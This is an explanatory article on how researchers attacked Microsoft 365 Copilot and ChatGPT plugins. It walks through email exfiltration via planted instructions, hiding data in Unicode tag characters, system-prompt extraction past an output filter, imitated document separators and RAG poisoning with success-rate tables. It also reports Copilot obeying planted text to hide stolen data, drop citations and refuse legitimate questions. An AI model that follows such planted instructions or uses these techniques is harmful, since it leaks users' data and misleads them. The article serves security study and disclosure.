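Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how Rehberger had found the same weakness in ChatGPT in 2023. He first saw a web page make ChatGPT search for flights through a plugin from the travel company Expedia. He then tried a plugin from Zapier, a company that connects online services, which could read the user's email. His web page contained instructions for ChatGPT to fetch the latest email, summarize it in 20 words and open an address on his server that included the summary, and ChatGPT followed them without the user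 clicking anything.

That attack worked only on ChatGPT users who had given a plugin access to their email, whereas every Microsoft 365 Copilot customer had the search function. But ChatGPT could open the attacker's address itself through a browsing plugin. Copilot could not visit web pages, so Rehberger needed the victim to open the address.

Zapier responded by asking users to confirm such actions while logged in to its own service. A confirmation link inside the chat would have been weaker, because ChatGPT could have followed planted instructions to open that link too.

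A search becomes dangerous if the assistant can then send the results somewhere. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger therefore counts retrieving data among the sensitive operations that an assistant should not run automatically. Microsoft had an understandable reason not to ask for confirmation before each search. A search changes nothing and looks much less dangerous than sending an email or deleting a file, and users would soon tire of approving every one.

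Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* suggests a less restrictive rule of not running sensitive functions automatically once the prompt contains untrusted text. The software would have to track the source of each piece of text. The rule would probably stop the attack on Copilot, but it would also interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Most people's inboxes contain mail from outside the company, so after summarizing recent emails, Copilot would almost always need permission for its next search.

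### How text disappears into a link

Rehberger had ruled out images as a way to get the data out, so he used a link. But a victim might notice their own sales figures at the end of the address.

He solved this with tag characters, a little-used part of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called a code point. They were meant to label the language of a text. The Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* says that this use is now deprecated, but that some flag emoji still rely on them. The emoji for England's flag, for example, is a black flag emoji followed by tag characters that spell a code for England. Software that doesn't recognize tag characters is supposed to display nothing in their place.

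Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* reports that on January 11, 2024, the researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could read Unicode tag characters. He pasted in ordinary-looking text that contained hidden instructions, and ChatGPT followed them and created an image. Kai Greshake soon pointed out that models could write in tag characters too. The attack on Copilot relied on this ability, because the model had to hide the stolen text.

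A tag character's code point is 0xE0000 plus the ASCII code of the character it stands for. (The prefix "0x" marks a hexadecimal number, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F.) The ASCII code for "h" is 0x68, so the hidden "h" is 0xE0068, usually written U+E0068. The Unicode Consortium's *Tags* (2024) lists it as "tag Latin small letter h". To decode a message, the attacker subtracts 0xE0000 from each code point.

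The characters change form once more when the victim clicks. Web addresses can contain only certain ASCII characters, so the browser converts any other character into bytes and writes each byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. A tag character takes up four bytes and therefore becomes 12 characters. This is what happens to "h" and to an invented login code, 482913:

| Character | ASCII code | Tag character | What the browser sends |
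|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0x68 | U+E0068 | %F3%A0%81%A8 |
| 4 | 0x34 | U+E0034 | %F3%A0%80%B4 |
| 8 | 0x38 | U+E0038 | %F3%A0%80%B8 |
| 2 | 0x32 | U+E0032 | %F3%A0%80%B2 |
| 9 | 0x39 | U+E0039 | %F3%A0%80%B9 |
| 1 | 0x31 | U+E0031 | %F3%A0%80%B1 |
| 3 | 0x33 | U+E0033 | %F3%A0%80%B3 |

The six-digit code is invisible in the link in Copilot's answer, but it adds 72 characters to the address that reaches the attacker. In Base64, which Rehberger used against Bing Chat, the same code would take eight. A 500-character email would become 6,000 characters in tag form, and some web servers reject addresses that long, so the method is best suited to short secrets.

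The disguise is also imperfect. Holding the mouse pointer over the sample link in Embrace The Red shows that something is wrong with the address. A cautious employee could check a link from Copilot the same way.

ASCII smuggling was probably the easiest step in the attack on Copilot to replace, since an attacker might not need invisible characters. In December 2023, Rehberger reported a similar flaw in Amazon Q for Business, Amazon's assistant for companies. Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* explains that planted text made the assistant write a link that the user saw only as the words "Sign In". The link's address contained a readable summary of the user's messages. ASCII smuggling is useful when the address itself is displayed, and it might get past a filter that looks for readable secrets.

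### Why the attacker included an example

The model had to write characters that rarely appear in ordinary text. To help it, Rehberger included an example in the malicious email, a link with the words "hello, today is a good day" hidden in it. He says this made Copilot better at hiding text. In this technique, called in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training.

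In UTF-8, every hidden digit begins with the bytes F3 A0 80 and every hidden lowercase letter begins with F3 A0 81. Only the last byte differs within each group. Many models break rare characters into bytes, so an example would show the model which bytes to repeat and which to vary. This may be why one example was enough, although Rehberger did not publish a comparison with an email that had none.

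Later experiments support the idea that models handle these characters much better with help. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. With no tools and no explanation of the code, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. When the instruction was in tag characters, Claude Opus 4 followed it every time if the prompt pointed out the characters and the model could run short programs to decode them.

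The experiment's percentages do not apply to Copilot's task, because the experiment tested reading and Copilot had to write. According to Graves, an attacker who controls only a document also could not supply the explanations, because they were in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Rehberger's attack shows a way around this limit, at least for writing, because his email contained its own example.

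### Seven months from report to publication

Rehberger first reported the problem six days after Goodside's discovery. This is the record for 2024, mostly from his own timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 17 | Rehberger tells MSRC that Copilot is vulnerable to ASCII smuggling |
| January 18 | MSRC closes the report as low severity; he objects and gets no reply |
| February 10 | He opens a new report, with a complete attack that steals sales data |
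| February 13 | Microsoft opens an internal case |
| March 14 | He sends the attack that steals Slack codes |
| April 8 | He says he plans to present the attack at HackSpaceCon, a security conference |
| April 9 | Microsoft asks for time until the end of May |
| April 10 | He agrees to leave it out of the talk |
| May 16 | MSRC says that the team is still working on a comprehensive fix |
| July 2 | He asks for news because his attack has stopped working |
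| July 27 | He asks again and says he intends to publish in August |
| July 31 | Microsoft asks to see a draft, and he sends one |
| August 22 | MSRC says it has no concerns about publication |
| August 24 | He presents the attack at HITCON CMT, a conference in Taiwan |
| August 26 | His blog post appears |

The last date comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*.

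Rehberger objected on January 18 that the flaw would not be low severity as part of a chain of attacks. Microsoft's decision is still defensible. Invisible text alone doesn't let an attacker steal anything, and almost any odd behavior could be useful in some larger attack. If a team rated every report by the worst chain anyone could imagine, it would have trouble deciding what to fix first.

But reviewers who rate each flaw separately may never consider the theft that the flaws make possible together. On their own, a search only reads data, a link is a normal part of an answer, and hidden characters look like a curiosity. Rehberger had to build the whole attack to show the danger. A less persistent researcher might have given up when the first report was closed, but he did it within 23 days.

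The theft of sales figures probably changed Microsoft's mind. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that the theft of Slack login codes helped, but Microsoft had opened its case a month before it received the report of that attack.

The fix took much longer than the one for Bing Chat. Rehberger wrote on July 2 that his attack no longer worked, a little over 20 weeks after the first complete attack, though it may have stopped working earlier. In *Trust No AI*, he dates the fix to July.

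During the wait, Rehberger publicly explained ASCII smuggling without revealing what it could do to Copilot. *New Important Instructions*, his slides for HackSpaceCon (Rehberger, 2024), shows how links and email addresses can carry hidden data. An attacker who saw the slides would still have had to discover that an email could make Copilot search the mailbox. Cisco, which sells software to block such attacks, reported little sign that anyone except researchers was using tag characters against language models.

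### What Rehberger recommended and what changed

Rehberger's report recommended that Copilot stop processing or displaying tag characters, stop running tools automatically, and ideally stop displaying clickable links.

Filtering out tag characters is the easiest of these and takes only a line or two of code. Cisco notes that the main drawback is that it can break some flag emoji. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* advises developers to filter both the text that enters the prompt and the model's answer. For the Copilot attack, filtering the answer matters more because the model creates the hidden text itself.

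A filter for tag characters alone would miss text hidden in other ways. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes a code that can represent anything with just two invisible characters. Graves tested such a code, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the hidden instructions when it had a hint about the code and could run programs. It almost never followed instructions hidden in tag characters. An attacker can also put readable text behind an innocent-looking label, as in the Amazon case, and no filter for invisible characters would catch that.

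Removing links would have stopped the theft even if the model had obeyed every other instruction. It would also have made Copilot less useful, because people often want to open the pages its answers mention.

This seems to be what Microsoft did. In August, Rehberger wrote that Copilot appeared to have stopped displaying links a few months earlier and that the attacks he had sent to Microsoft no longer worked. He asked MSRC to explain the fix so that other companies could learn from it, but got no answer. He therefore did not know which of his recommendations Microsoft had followed, or whether the missing links were the whole fix.

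Copilot's earlier handling of links makes this harder to work out. He mentioned in a post about Amazon, from around the start of 2024, that Microsoft 365 Chat was already replacing links with a notice that it had removed a URL for privacy reasons. Yet Copilot displayed his malicious links in February and March. Perhaps the removal applied only to some links, or Microsoft had switched it off for a time. The later change may have broadened an existing protection.

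A change to the underlying model could also have helped. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* says that OpenAI, whose models Copilot used, seemed to be the only company to have dealt with tag characters in the model or its API. It is unclear whether this affected Copilot before July 2024.

Rehberger noted in August that planted text could still control Copilot's answers, and he later found that it could still start searches. Embrace The Red describes an attack he reported in October 2025, in which a user opened a malicious Word document and typed only "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot then searched for an email with a particular subject, as the document instructed. The stolen text was sent out in the address of a font, which loaded without a click. Microsoft finished fixing this in March 2026. Blocking links had stopped one way of sending data out, but an attacker who found another could use the same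 kind of search again.

### How much protection the click gave

The attack failed if the victim did not click the link, and victims had some chance to notice the attack. They had asked for the key points of a document and received only a link to an unfamiliar site. The link's full address also looked strange to anyone who checked it.

Copilot's reply left out the answer and presented the link as the way to see the details, which gave the victim a reason to click. The request to click also came from the company's own assistant, in response to a question the victim had just asked. Rehberger did not test how many people would click.

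The victim agreed to open a web page and had no obvious way to know that the address contained an email, so the click also didn't show Copilot what the victim wanted to send. Designers often ask a person to approve a risky action on the assumption that the person can see what it will do. Embrace The Red warned in January 2024 that hidden text could undermine this kind of approval.

The victim might not need to click the link. Slack, Discord and Teams can open links automatically to show a preview, and Rehberger's *Trust No AI* lists this as another way to leak data. If a victim pasted the link from Copilot's answer into a chat, the preview could send the hidden text to the attacker. Rehberger did not demonstrate this with Copilot.

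The need for a click probably reduced the number of victims more than the harm to each. It also limited each theft to the contents of one link, whereas the images that Samoilenko described could send every new question to the attacker. But an attacker can send the same email to hundreds of employees with almost no effort, and one stolen login code may be enough to break into another system.

A one-click attack can be harder to spot than Rehberger's. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes one, since patched, that could expose emails, files and login codes. The victim clicked a malicious link before Copilot did anything. The link used a trusted Microsoft domain, so checking for an unfamiliar site would not have helped.

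## One shared file that changes Copilot's answer

In Rehberger's tests, the victim asked Copilot about the email or document that contained the attack. In the summer of 2024, Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity showed that this was unnecessary. He wrote files that Copilot fetched by itself when someone asked an ordinary question, and that changed its answer. Zenity Labs published most of this work between July 15 and August 8, around the time of the Black Hat security conference, where the company also presented. Zenity had products to sell, and its posts give no success rates, but they describe failed attempts as well as successful ones, which makes it easier to see what the attack depended on.

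### How Copilot labeled what it fetched

Zenity's researchers began with the system prompt, Microsoft's standing instructions to the model. Zenity Labs' *Stealing Copilot's System Prompt* says that Copilot refused a direct request for it. When the researchers presented the request as a word game, Copilot started writing the prompt out, but then the whole answer disappeared. They guessed that separate software was checking the output and had recognized the prompt, so they asked for it in a simple cipher. The encoded text got past the check, and they had ChatGPT decode it.

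The recovered text named two functions, including the one that searched the company's data. The researchers later learned that they had recovered only part of the prompt.

This system prompt was probably genuine, although a model can invent a convincing one. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* quotes the prompt's rule that Copilot must refuse to discuss its instructions. The same rule appears in a September 2024 version that Rehberger recovered by other methods and Embrace The Red reproduced in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Generated Images Accessible Without Authentication*. By then, Microsoft had split the search function into separate ones for chats, emails, files, meetings and people.

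Sharbat next wanted to know how Copilot separated a retrieved document from the user's question. Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot’s RAG System* describes how he gave Copilot two tasks in one message. The first was to summarize a document, which ensured that the document was in the prompt. The second was to write out the prompt backward from the end until it reached a phrase in his question. He expected this output to include the separator.

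Most of the answers began sensibly and then turned into nearly random words. Because a model's answers vary, he kept running almost the same prompt. After dozens of attempts, Copilot printed the contents of a file called "My Song", along with its title, type and last-modified time.

The type and time matched the real file. Sharbat still worried that Copilot had made up the rest, and he considered the output worthless unless he could reproduce it. He asked for the "document snippet", a phrase that Copilot often used, and included a label from the first answer. Copilot printed the layout again in more detail, showing the file's metadata, then the word "Snippet", then text from the file.

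Repetition is a sensible test, because invented details tend to change from one run to the next. This repeat was not fully independent, though. The second request contained a label from the first answer, and Copilot could have built on it. The match with the real file is better evidence. Two weeks later, Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages* reported that the same method had produced similar layouts for other kinds of content:

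| Content | Metadata that Copilot printed | Label on the text |
|---|---|---|
| File | Title, file type, time of last change | "Snippet" |
| Email | Sender's name, email address, time received, content type | "Snippets" |
| Teams message | Much the same as for an email | "Snippets", with an extra "From" field inside |

Sharbat compared these labels with the separators that make SQL injection possible. On a badly written site, a visitor can type a quotation mark to end a value such as a surname early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. An attacker has to know which character ends the value. Sharbat hoped that if a file contained an imitation of Copilot's label, the model would treat the text after it as outside the file.

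The comparison is imperfect because the right character works every time on a vulnerable site, while a copied label can at most make a model more likely to misread the text that follows.

### Retrieving the file and believing it

RAG poisoning means planting a document to make Copilot give a chosen false answer. According to Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning*, from August 3, Copilot must retrieve the document when the user asks the target question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer.

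The idea came from an academic paper, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which had named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition about six months earlier. Zenity generated its false text with instructions that match the paper's almost word for word, so it was in effect trying the paper's method on a commercial product.

In the systems that Zou and colleagues studied, a program converts the question and every stored text into vectors, lists of numbers like those in Copilot's semantic index. It then retrieves the *k* texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The attacker plants a text P made of two parts joined together:

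P = S + I

The passage I is meant to meet the generation condition. It states the false answer as fact in about 30 words. If the question is who runs OpenAI and the target answer is Tim Cook, the passage describes Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI. The researchers had GPT-4 write the passage, then gave it to a model on its own and checked whether the model produced the target answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 tried again. On average this took fewer than three attempts.

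S is meant to get the whole text retrieved. An attacker who knows the retrieval program's internals can optimize S mathematically. Zou and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows nothing about the program and can't test it. In that case, they used the target question itself as S. A question is most similar in meaning to itself, so putting it first brings the vector of the whole text closer to the question's.

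They tested each part separately on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set with a database of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five texts per question.

- The question alone almost always got retrieved, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time, because the text contained no answer.
- The false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time. Planted texts made up only 48% of those retrieved.
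- Together they succeeded 97% of the time, and 96% of the retrieved texts were planted.

The combined text also succeeded 99% of the time on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 91% on MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. These results are for PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, but the text worked about as well on GPT-4.

The attack was also hard to detect. A common filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but it couldn't reliably tell the planted texts from genuine ones because they were fluent prose. When the system was tested on 1,000 other questions, it retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them and never changed its answer because of one. Someone who tested the poisoned system with a few random questions would probably find nothing wrong.

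### Whether one document is enough

The full title of Zenity's post says that one document is all an attacker needs. The famous figures from *PoisonedRAG* don't support this, because five planted texts could fill all five places in the prompt. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted, and the attack became much weaker when most of them were genuine:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
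|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Even the figures for one planted text are probably too high. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response went on to reject it. With five planted texts, this count differed little from human judgments. But the difference was large when Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran the attack on HotpotQA with one planted text and a small open model. Of 100 responses, 60 contained the false answer, but a language model judged that only 35 endorsed it.

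One document can still be enough to change the answer if nothing contradicts it. The database in these experiments held millions of passages, often including several with the right answer, but a company may have only one file on a particular contract or supplier, and on some questions it has none. The model may also be able to answer from its training who wrote a famous song, but not what a supplier's account number is.

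*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a defense in which the model compares retrieved passages with its own knowledge before it answers. With GPT-5.2, this cut the success rate of a single *PoisonedRAG*-style text from 40–66% to 9%. All the questions were about public facts, and the defense would presumably help much less with a company's private ones.

The retrieval condition is also less certain than Zenity suggested. Sharbat wrote that the system would definitely retrieve a file that started with the target question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 collections in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. On one, a database of arguments, it got the planted text into the top five only about 20% of the time. But their planted text was an instruction unrelated to the question, and without the question in front, it never reached the top five in any collection. The false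 passage in *PoisonedRAG* was on the same subject as the question, so it helped with retrieval too.

An attacker doesn't have to guess the victim's exact words. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, the attack with five texts still worked 79% to 93% of the time. Copilot also does some rephrasing, since the model writes the search query. Its search works differently from the ones in these experiments. Microsoft says it combines similarity of meaning with keyword matching and ranks results partly by a user's connections to other people. A file from a close colleague might therefore rank above one from a stranger, though nobody in this research measured that.

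### A false chief executive

Zenity's demonstration on Copilot involves two fictional employees of the same company, Jane Smith and Kris Smith. They have fallen out, and Jane wants to mislead Kris.

1. Jane chooses a target question, "Who is the next CEO of Microsoft", and a target answer, "Tamir Sharbat". (Sharbat used his own name.)
2. She enters both into a customized version of ChatGPT, which writes a short passage that supports the answer.
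3. She pastes the passage into a Word file, puts the target question above it and names the file "Microsoft Update".
4. She shares the file with Kris. He hasn't checked his email, so he doesn't know about it.
5. Kris asks Copilot who the next chief executive of Microsoft is. Copilot searches the files he has permission to read, finds Jane's and puts its text into the prompt.
6. Copilot replies that it is Tamir Sharbat, and cites the file.

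Kris never opened or accepted the file. Zenity Labs explains that Copilot's search included it anyway because he and Jane belonged to the same tenant, which is a company's own area of Microsoft 365, with its accounts and data.

This seems to contradict what Microsoft staff had been telling customers. In an online question session that Sarah Gilbert (2023) announced, Scott Schnoll, then a Microsoft employee, wrote that permission to read a document "isn't enough" and that the user had to access it before it entered their semantic index. *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) reported a similar result from an independent test a month before Zenity's post. The test used a document about an invented camera, the Bunsen BX7, shared through a link that anyone in the company could open. Copilot found nothing about the camera until a second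 user opened the link, and then it found and cited the document.

The most likely explanation is that the files were shared in different ways. A company-wide link gives a person access only after they click it. Jane apparently shared her file with Kris by name, which gave him permission immediately. Schnoll's answer was broader, but it was about the semantic index, and Copilot could also find files through ordinary keyword search. Zenity did not investigate this. If this explanation is right, an attacker who posted a company-wide link in a busy Teams channel would reach only the colleagues who clicked it, but could reach the others by sharing the file with them by name.

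The question was also easy to poison. Microsoft had not announced a new chief executive, so Kris's files were unlikely to contain a competing answer. A question about money would usually have a real answer in a file, and Sharbat had trouble when he tried one.

### From false facts to instructions

Jane's file made a false claim but contained no instructions. Copilot answered from the documents it found, as Microsoft designed it to do. Even a model that never followed instructions in a document could have made the same mistake. To avoid it, Copilot would have needed some way to judge whether Jane was a reliable source on the subject.

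An injected instruction, by contrast, makes the model abandon the user's request. This gives the attacker more freedom, because they can make Copilot run a search or write whatever they want. But defenders can look for the instruction, and a better-trained model may ignore it.

In 2024, planting false facts seemed to work better than planting instructions. Zou and colleagues compared their attack, which used false passages, with planted texts that ordered the model to give the false answer. The false passages worked 97%, 99% and 91% of the time on the three collections, and the orders worked 62%, 93% and 71% of the time. Much of the gap came from retrieval. The difference was small on HotpotQA, the second collection, where the system retrieved nearly all the planted texts of both kinds.

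The order has since reversed on some models. Zhurekbay and colleagues planted one text per question and tried several designs. One came from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and presents the right answer as out of date and the false one as a recent correction. These are the lowest and highest success rates across the same three collections:

| What the single planted text does | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
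|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer, as in *PoisonedRAG* | 25–44% | 40–66% | 30–46% |
| Presents the false answer as an update | 36–57% | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| Orders the model to give the false answer | 36–59% | 91–99% | 53–57% |

These figures also count every response that contains the false answer, so they may be too high. They still show that newer models are not consistently safer. The "update" is a difficult case for a company because suppliers sometimes change their bank accounts, and a good assistant should prefer the latest details.

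In Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection*, published three days after the post about Jane and Kris, Sharbat first tested whether Copilot would follow instructions in a file. He asked it to summarize a document that contained an instruction to print ten emojis instead, and Copilot printed the emojis. The instruction was written as if it were part of the user's request. It also exploited a system prompt rule against harmful content by suggesting that a summary would cause offense.

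As Sharbat pointed out, this test was very artificial. He knew what the request would be and named the file in it, and the emojis were harmless. For a more realistic attack, he combined the instruction with RAG poisoning. The new file began with a passage about katanas, a kind of Japanese sword, written so that Copilot would retrieve it for a question about them. Next came an imitation of the label he had recovered in July, and then the instruction, which the label was meant to make seem to lie outside the document. When he asked Copilot what it knew about katanas, it replied with emojis.

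He thought he had finished, but the same design failed on a useful target, a question about the bank details of a company called Gamma Inc. He eventually wanted to make Copilot give out a false account number, but for now the file only contained a request for emojis. Copilot ignored the request and gave the correct details from the real spreadsheet.

The imitated label had not been enough. One plausible reason is that the prompt now contained a direct answer to the question, so the model could answer without using the odd text in the other file. Sharbat doesn't say whether the prompt in his first attempt also included a genuine file about katanas.

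He found the solution in an article about attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggested starting the instructions with a signal that they were meant for the assistant. The attack worked when the file addressed Copilot by name, though Microsoft's software sometimes blocked the answer. He then replaced the name with a reference to a detail from the recovered system prompt that only Copilot would have. The blocking stopped, and Copilot printed emojis consistently, even with other files in the prompt.

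The later versions probably worked because they addressed the assistant more clearly, which made the text look more like an instruction to follow. A model answering a question about bank details has little reason to act on a sentence that could be meant for any reader. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that planted text works better when a model treats it as coming from a trusted source.

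The contribution of each part is harder to judge. Sharbat kept adding to the file and did not report removing anything, so the imitated label may have helped a lot or hardly at all. The leaked system prompt clearly helped him get around the blocking, because it gave him a name for Copilot that Microsoft's filter didn't look for. Companies sometimes treat such leaks as harmless because they contain no customer data, but this one was useful to an attacker.

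Two days later, Zenity Labs published a second post under the heading *Indirect Prompt Injection*, in which Sharbat replaced the emojis with other tasks. A user who asked about Gamma got an answer about Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In another test, Copilot carried out a list of the attacker's assignments. In a third, the file made Copilot search the web for the NBA champions, and it linked to the pages it had used.

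The web search is the most important of these results. Rehberger had shown that planted text could make Copilot search the victim's mailbox. A file could also make it search Bing, but only if the user had switched web search on. An attacker could use this to put a link to a chosen site into Copilot's answer, as long as Bing listed the site.

### What the attacker needed, and what the victim could see

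All of these demonstrations required access to the company's tenant. Jane had it because she was an employee. An intruder who had taken over someone's account would have it too, and Zenity hinted that a guest account, the kind companies give contractors, might be enough. Zenity also said that Copilot can't use a file from an unfamiliar sender outside the company until the user accepts it. If so, a file shared by an outsider is less dangerous than Rehberger's account of shared documents suggests.

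An insider has simpler ways to mislead a colleague, and Jane could have emailed Kris the same false news. But the file stayed available until Kris asked the question, and the answer then came from Copilot instead of from someone he had quarreled with. The false news could also reach people who would never read a message from her.

But Copilot's answer cited the file and showed Jane as its author. Sharbat admitted that this might raise questions. Kris could have wondered why Jane had written the announcement, and a later investigator would have had a name to start with. The citation protects people less if the attacker is using a stolen account, because it points to an innocent colleague whom the victim may trust.

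Zenity soon showed ways around both limits. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists a Black Hat demonstration in which Copilot gave false bank details alongside references to the original files. Zenity Labs also said that an attacker could deliver such instructions from outside the company, with no prior access to its systems.

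## ConfusedPilot: tests of poisoned company documents

The weakness of Jane's false announcement was that Copilot's answer named her as the author. In 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found that a planted file could also make Copilot leave out the citation. Other planted files made it ignore genuine documents on the same subject or refuse to answer. Copilot could keep using a file for a minute or more after its owner deleted it. The researchers called these attacks ConfusedPilot.

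SPARK Lab's web page for *ConfusedPilot* lists five researchers: Ayush RoyChowdhury, Mulong Luo, Prateek Sahu, Sarbartha Banerjee and Mohit Tiwari. Three of them presented the work at DEF CON, a hacker conference, on August 10, 2024, two days after Zenity's second post about instructions in files. The AI Village program (2024) lists the talk as *ConfusedPilot: Data Corruption and Leakage by Misusing Copilot for Microsoft 365*. The project page has a broader title, *Confused Deputy Risks in RAG-based LLMs*, but all the experiments in the team's paper are on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

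Tiwari directs the university's SPARK Lab and is also chief executive of Symmetry Systems, which sells software for protecting company data. He therefore had a commercial interest in showing that companies should monitor the documents their AI assistants read. The conference program listed only his university post, though the project page lists both.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

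1. Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's own directory, so that it could save statistics about its use.
2. The company also kept its billing records in that directory.
3. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information. One of them gave the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the compiler wrote over the billing records.

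Hardy concluded that the compiler had permissions from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. He proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who had no capability for the billing records couldn't give the compiler one.

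In the Texas researchers' version, the attacker is Eve, an untrusted employee. She can't change what her colleague Bob types into Copilot, but she can write a file that Copilot will find. Copilot, the deputy, searches with Bob's permissions, and he trusts its answers. When it adds Eve's text to his prompt, she can influence an answer she had no right to control. SPARK Lab counts both the model and Bob as victims.

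The comparison fits Rehberger's theft of email better than most of Eve's attacks. His planted text made Copilot use the victim's access to the mailbox, much as the customer made the compiler use its access to the billing file. Eve's report changes what Bob reads but doesn't give her access to any file.

Hardy's solution is also hard to apply here. The compiler handled its statistics and the customer's output separately, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. A language model doesn't separate Bob's question from Eve's text in this way. Even a perfect permission system wouldn't show which of two sales reports is true if Bob is allowed to read both.

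### A false sales report

The paper's examples are set at WeSellThneeds, a fictional company that sells fleece jackets in Whoville. Alice has written the genuine sales report for the fourth quarter. Eve writes a false one, in which sales have fallen sharply, and shares it with Alice and Bob. Bob then asks Copilot about jacket sales in Whoville.

Eve's first report contained only false figures, and the researchers describe it as a failed attack. Eve then added a sentence in which she gave her report priority over all others and told the reader not to cite them. Copilot then answered from Eve's report and did not mention Alice's. The researchers say the sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the report.

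This was much simpler than Zenity's file, which began with the victim's expected question. Copilot is already likely to retrieve a sales report for many questions about sales. Eve also didn't need a language model to write her text, whereas Zou and colleagues used one for *PoisonedRAG*. She could add the same sentence to a report on any topic.

In the printed example, Copilot's answer differs from Eve's report. The report lists revenue of $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million for three regions. The answer lists $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million, though the percentage falls are the same. The answer also includes a plan to shut down the company's marketing and sales operations in Whoville, which isn't in Eve's report. These mistakes may have come from Copilot or from the researchers when they prepared the example. The example is good evidence of which report Copilot used,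 but not of how accurately Copilot repeats a false one.

### Missing citations and refused answers

Copilot's answer still cited Eve's report, so Bob could have checked who wrote it and become suspicious. In the next attack, Eve added a request that Copilot not cite the document, giving privacy as the reason. Copilot repeated her false information and gave no source.

The researchers point out that Eve can mislead Bob if he trusts answers without citations, but that Copilot becomes much less useful if he rejects them all. They also suggest that he might assume the answer came from the model's general knowledge, though this seems unlikely for his own company's sales figures.

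A missing citation also makes an investigation harder. An administrator can check the audit log, which records what users do with Copilot, but according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), there was a way to make Copilot use a file without the log recording the file's name. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025.

In the third attack, Eve added a notice that the report was confidential and that nobody should share it. When Bob asked his question, Copilot replied that it could not respond because of a security policy. He could no longer reach Alice's report or Eve's through Copilot, though he could still open Alice's report himself if he knew where it was. Eve's file made Copilot refuse questions on a whole subject, whereas Rehberger's email had made it refuse only to summarize that email.

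The researchers give two explanations for the refusal. The notice may have set off Copilot's content filter, or the model may have treated everything in the prompt as confidential because of the notice in one document. The second explanation better accounts for the loss of Alice's report, but one refusal isn't enough to tell which is right. If the second is right, legitimate documents could also cause refusals by accident, since many contain confidentiality notices.

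The paper lists ten sentences across the three attacks. Some sound like commands, some sound like company policy, and one presents the false report as the latest information and the other reports as out of date. The researchers don't compare how well the sentences worked.

### How long the attacks took

The researchers mainly measured how long malicious documents took to change Copilot's answers. They built a large collection of company files by storing texts from HotpotQA in SharePoint, in 500 folders of 1,000 files each. They varied the number of genuine documents related to a question from 100 to 500 and planted one malicious document for every 100 genuine ones. They then asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until its answer changed.

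| Genuine documents on the topic | Seconds until Copilot ignored them | Seconds until it dropped the citation | Seconds until it refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 213 | 284 |
| 200 | 123 | 355 | 426 |
| 300 | 202 | 478 | 562 |
| 400 | 291 | 584 | 602 |
| 500 | 336 | 623 | 672 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where one planted document changed the answer even though 100 genuine ones covered the same topic. Planting ten times as many documents slowed every attack, and the slowest took 712 seconds, or almost 12 minutes. An attacker who plants the file a day before a meeting can easily tolerate that delay.

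These times don't measure how often the attacks succeeded. Copilot's answers vary at random, so the timing may have ended at a single bad answer, and the next might have been correct. The researchers report one time for each setting, without a range or the number of attempts. They also don't say how many changed answers would have fooled anyone.

ConfusedPilot attributes the delays to the time Copilot needs to index and retrieve more documents. This could explain the increase down each column, but not why a refusal took longer than a change of source, because indexing a file should take about the same time whatever sentence it contains.

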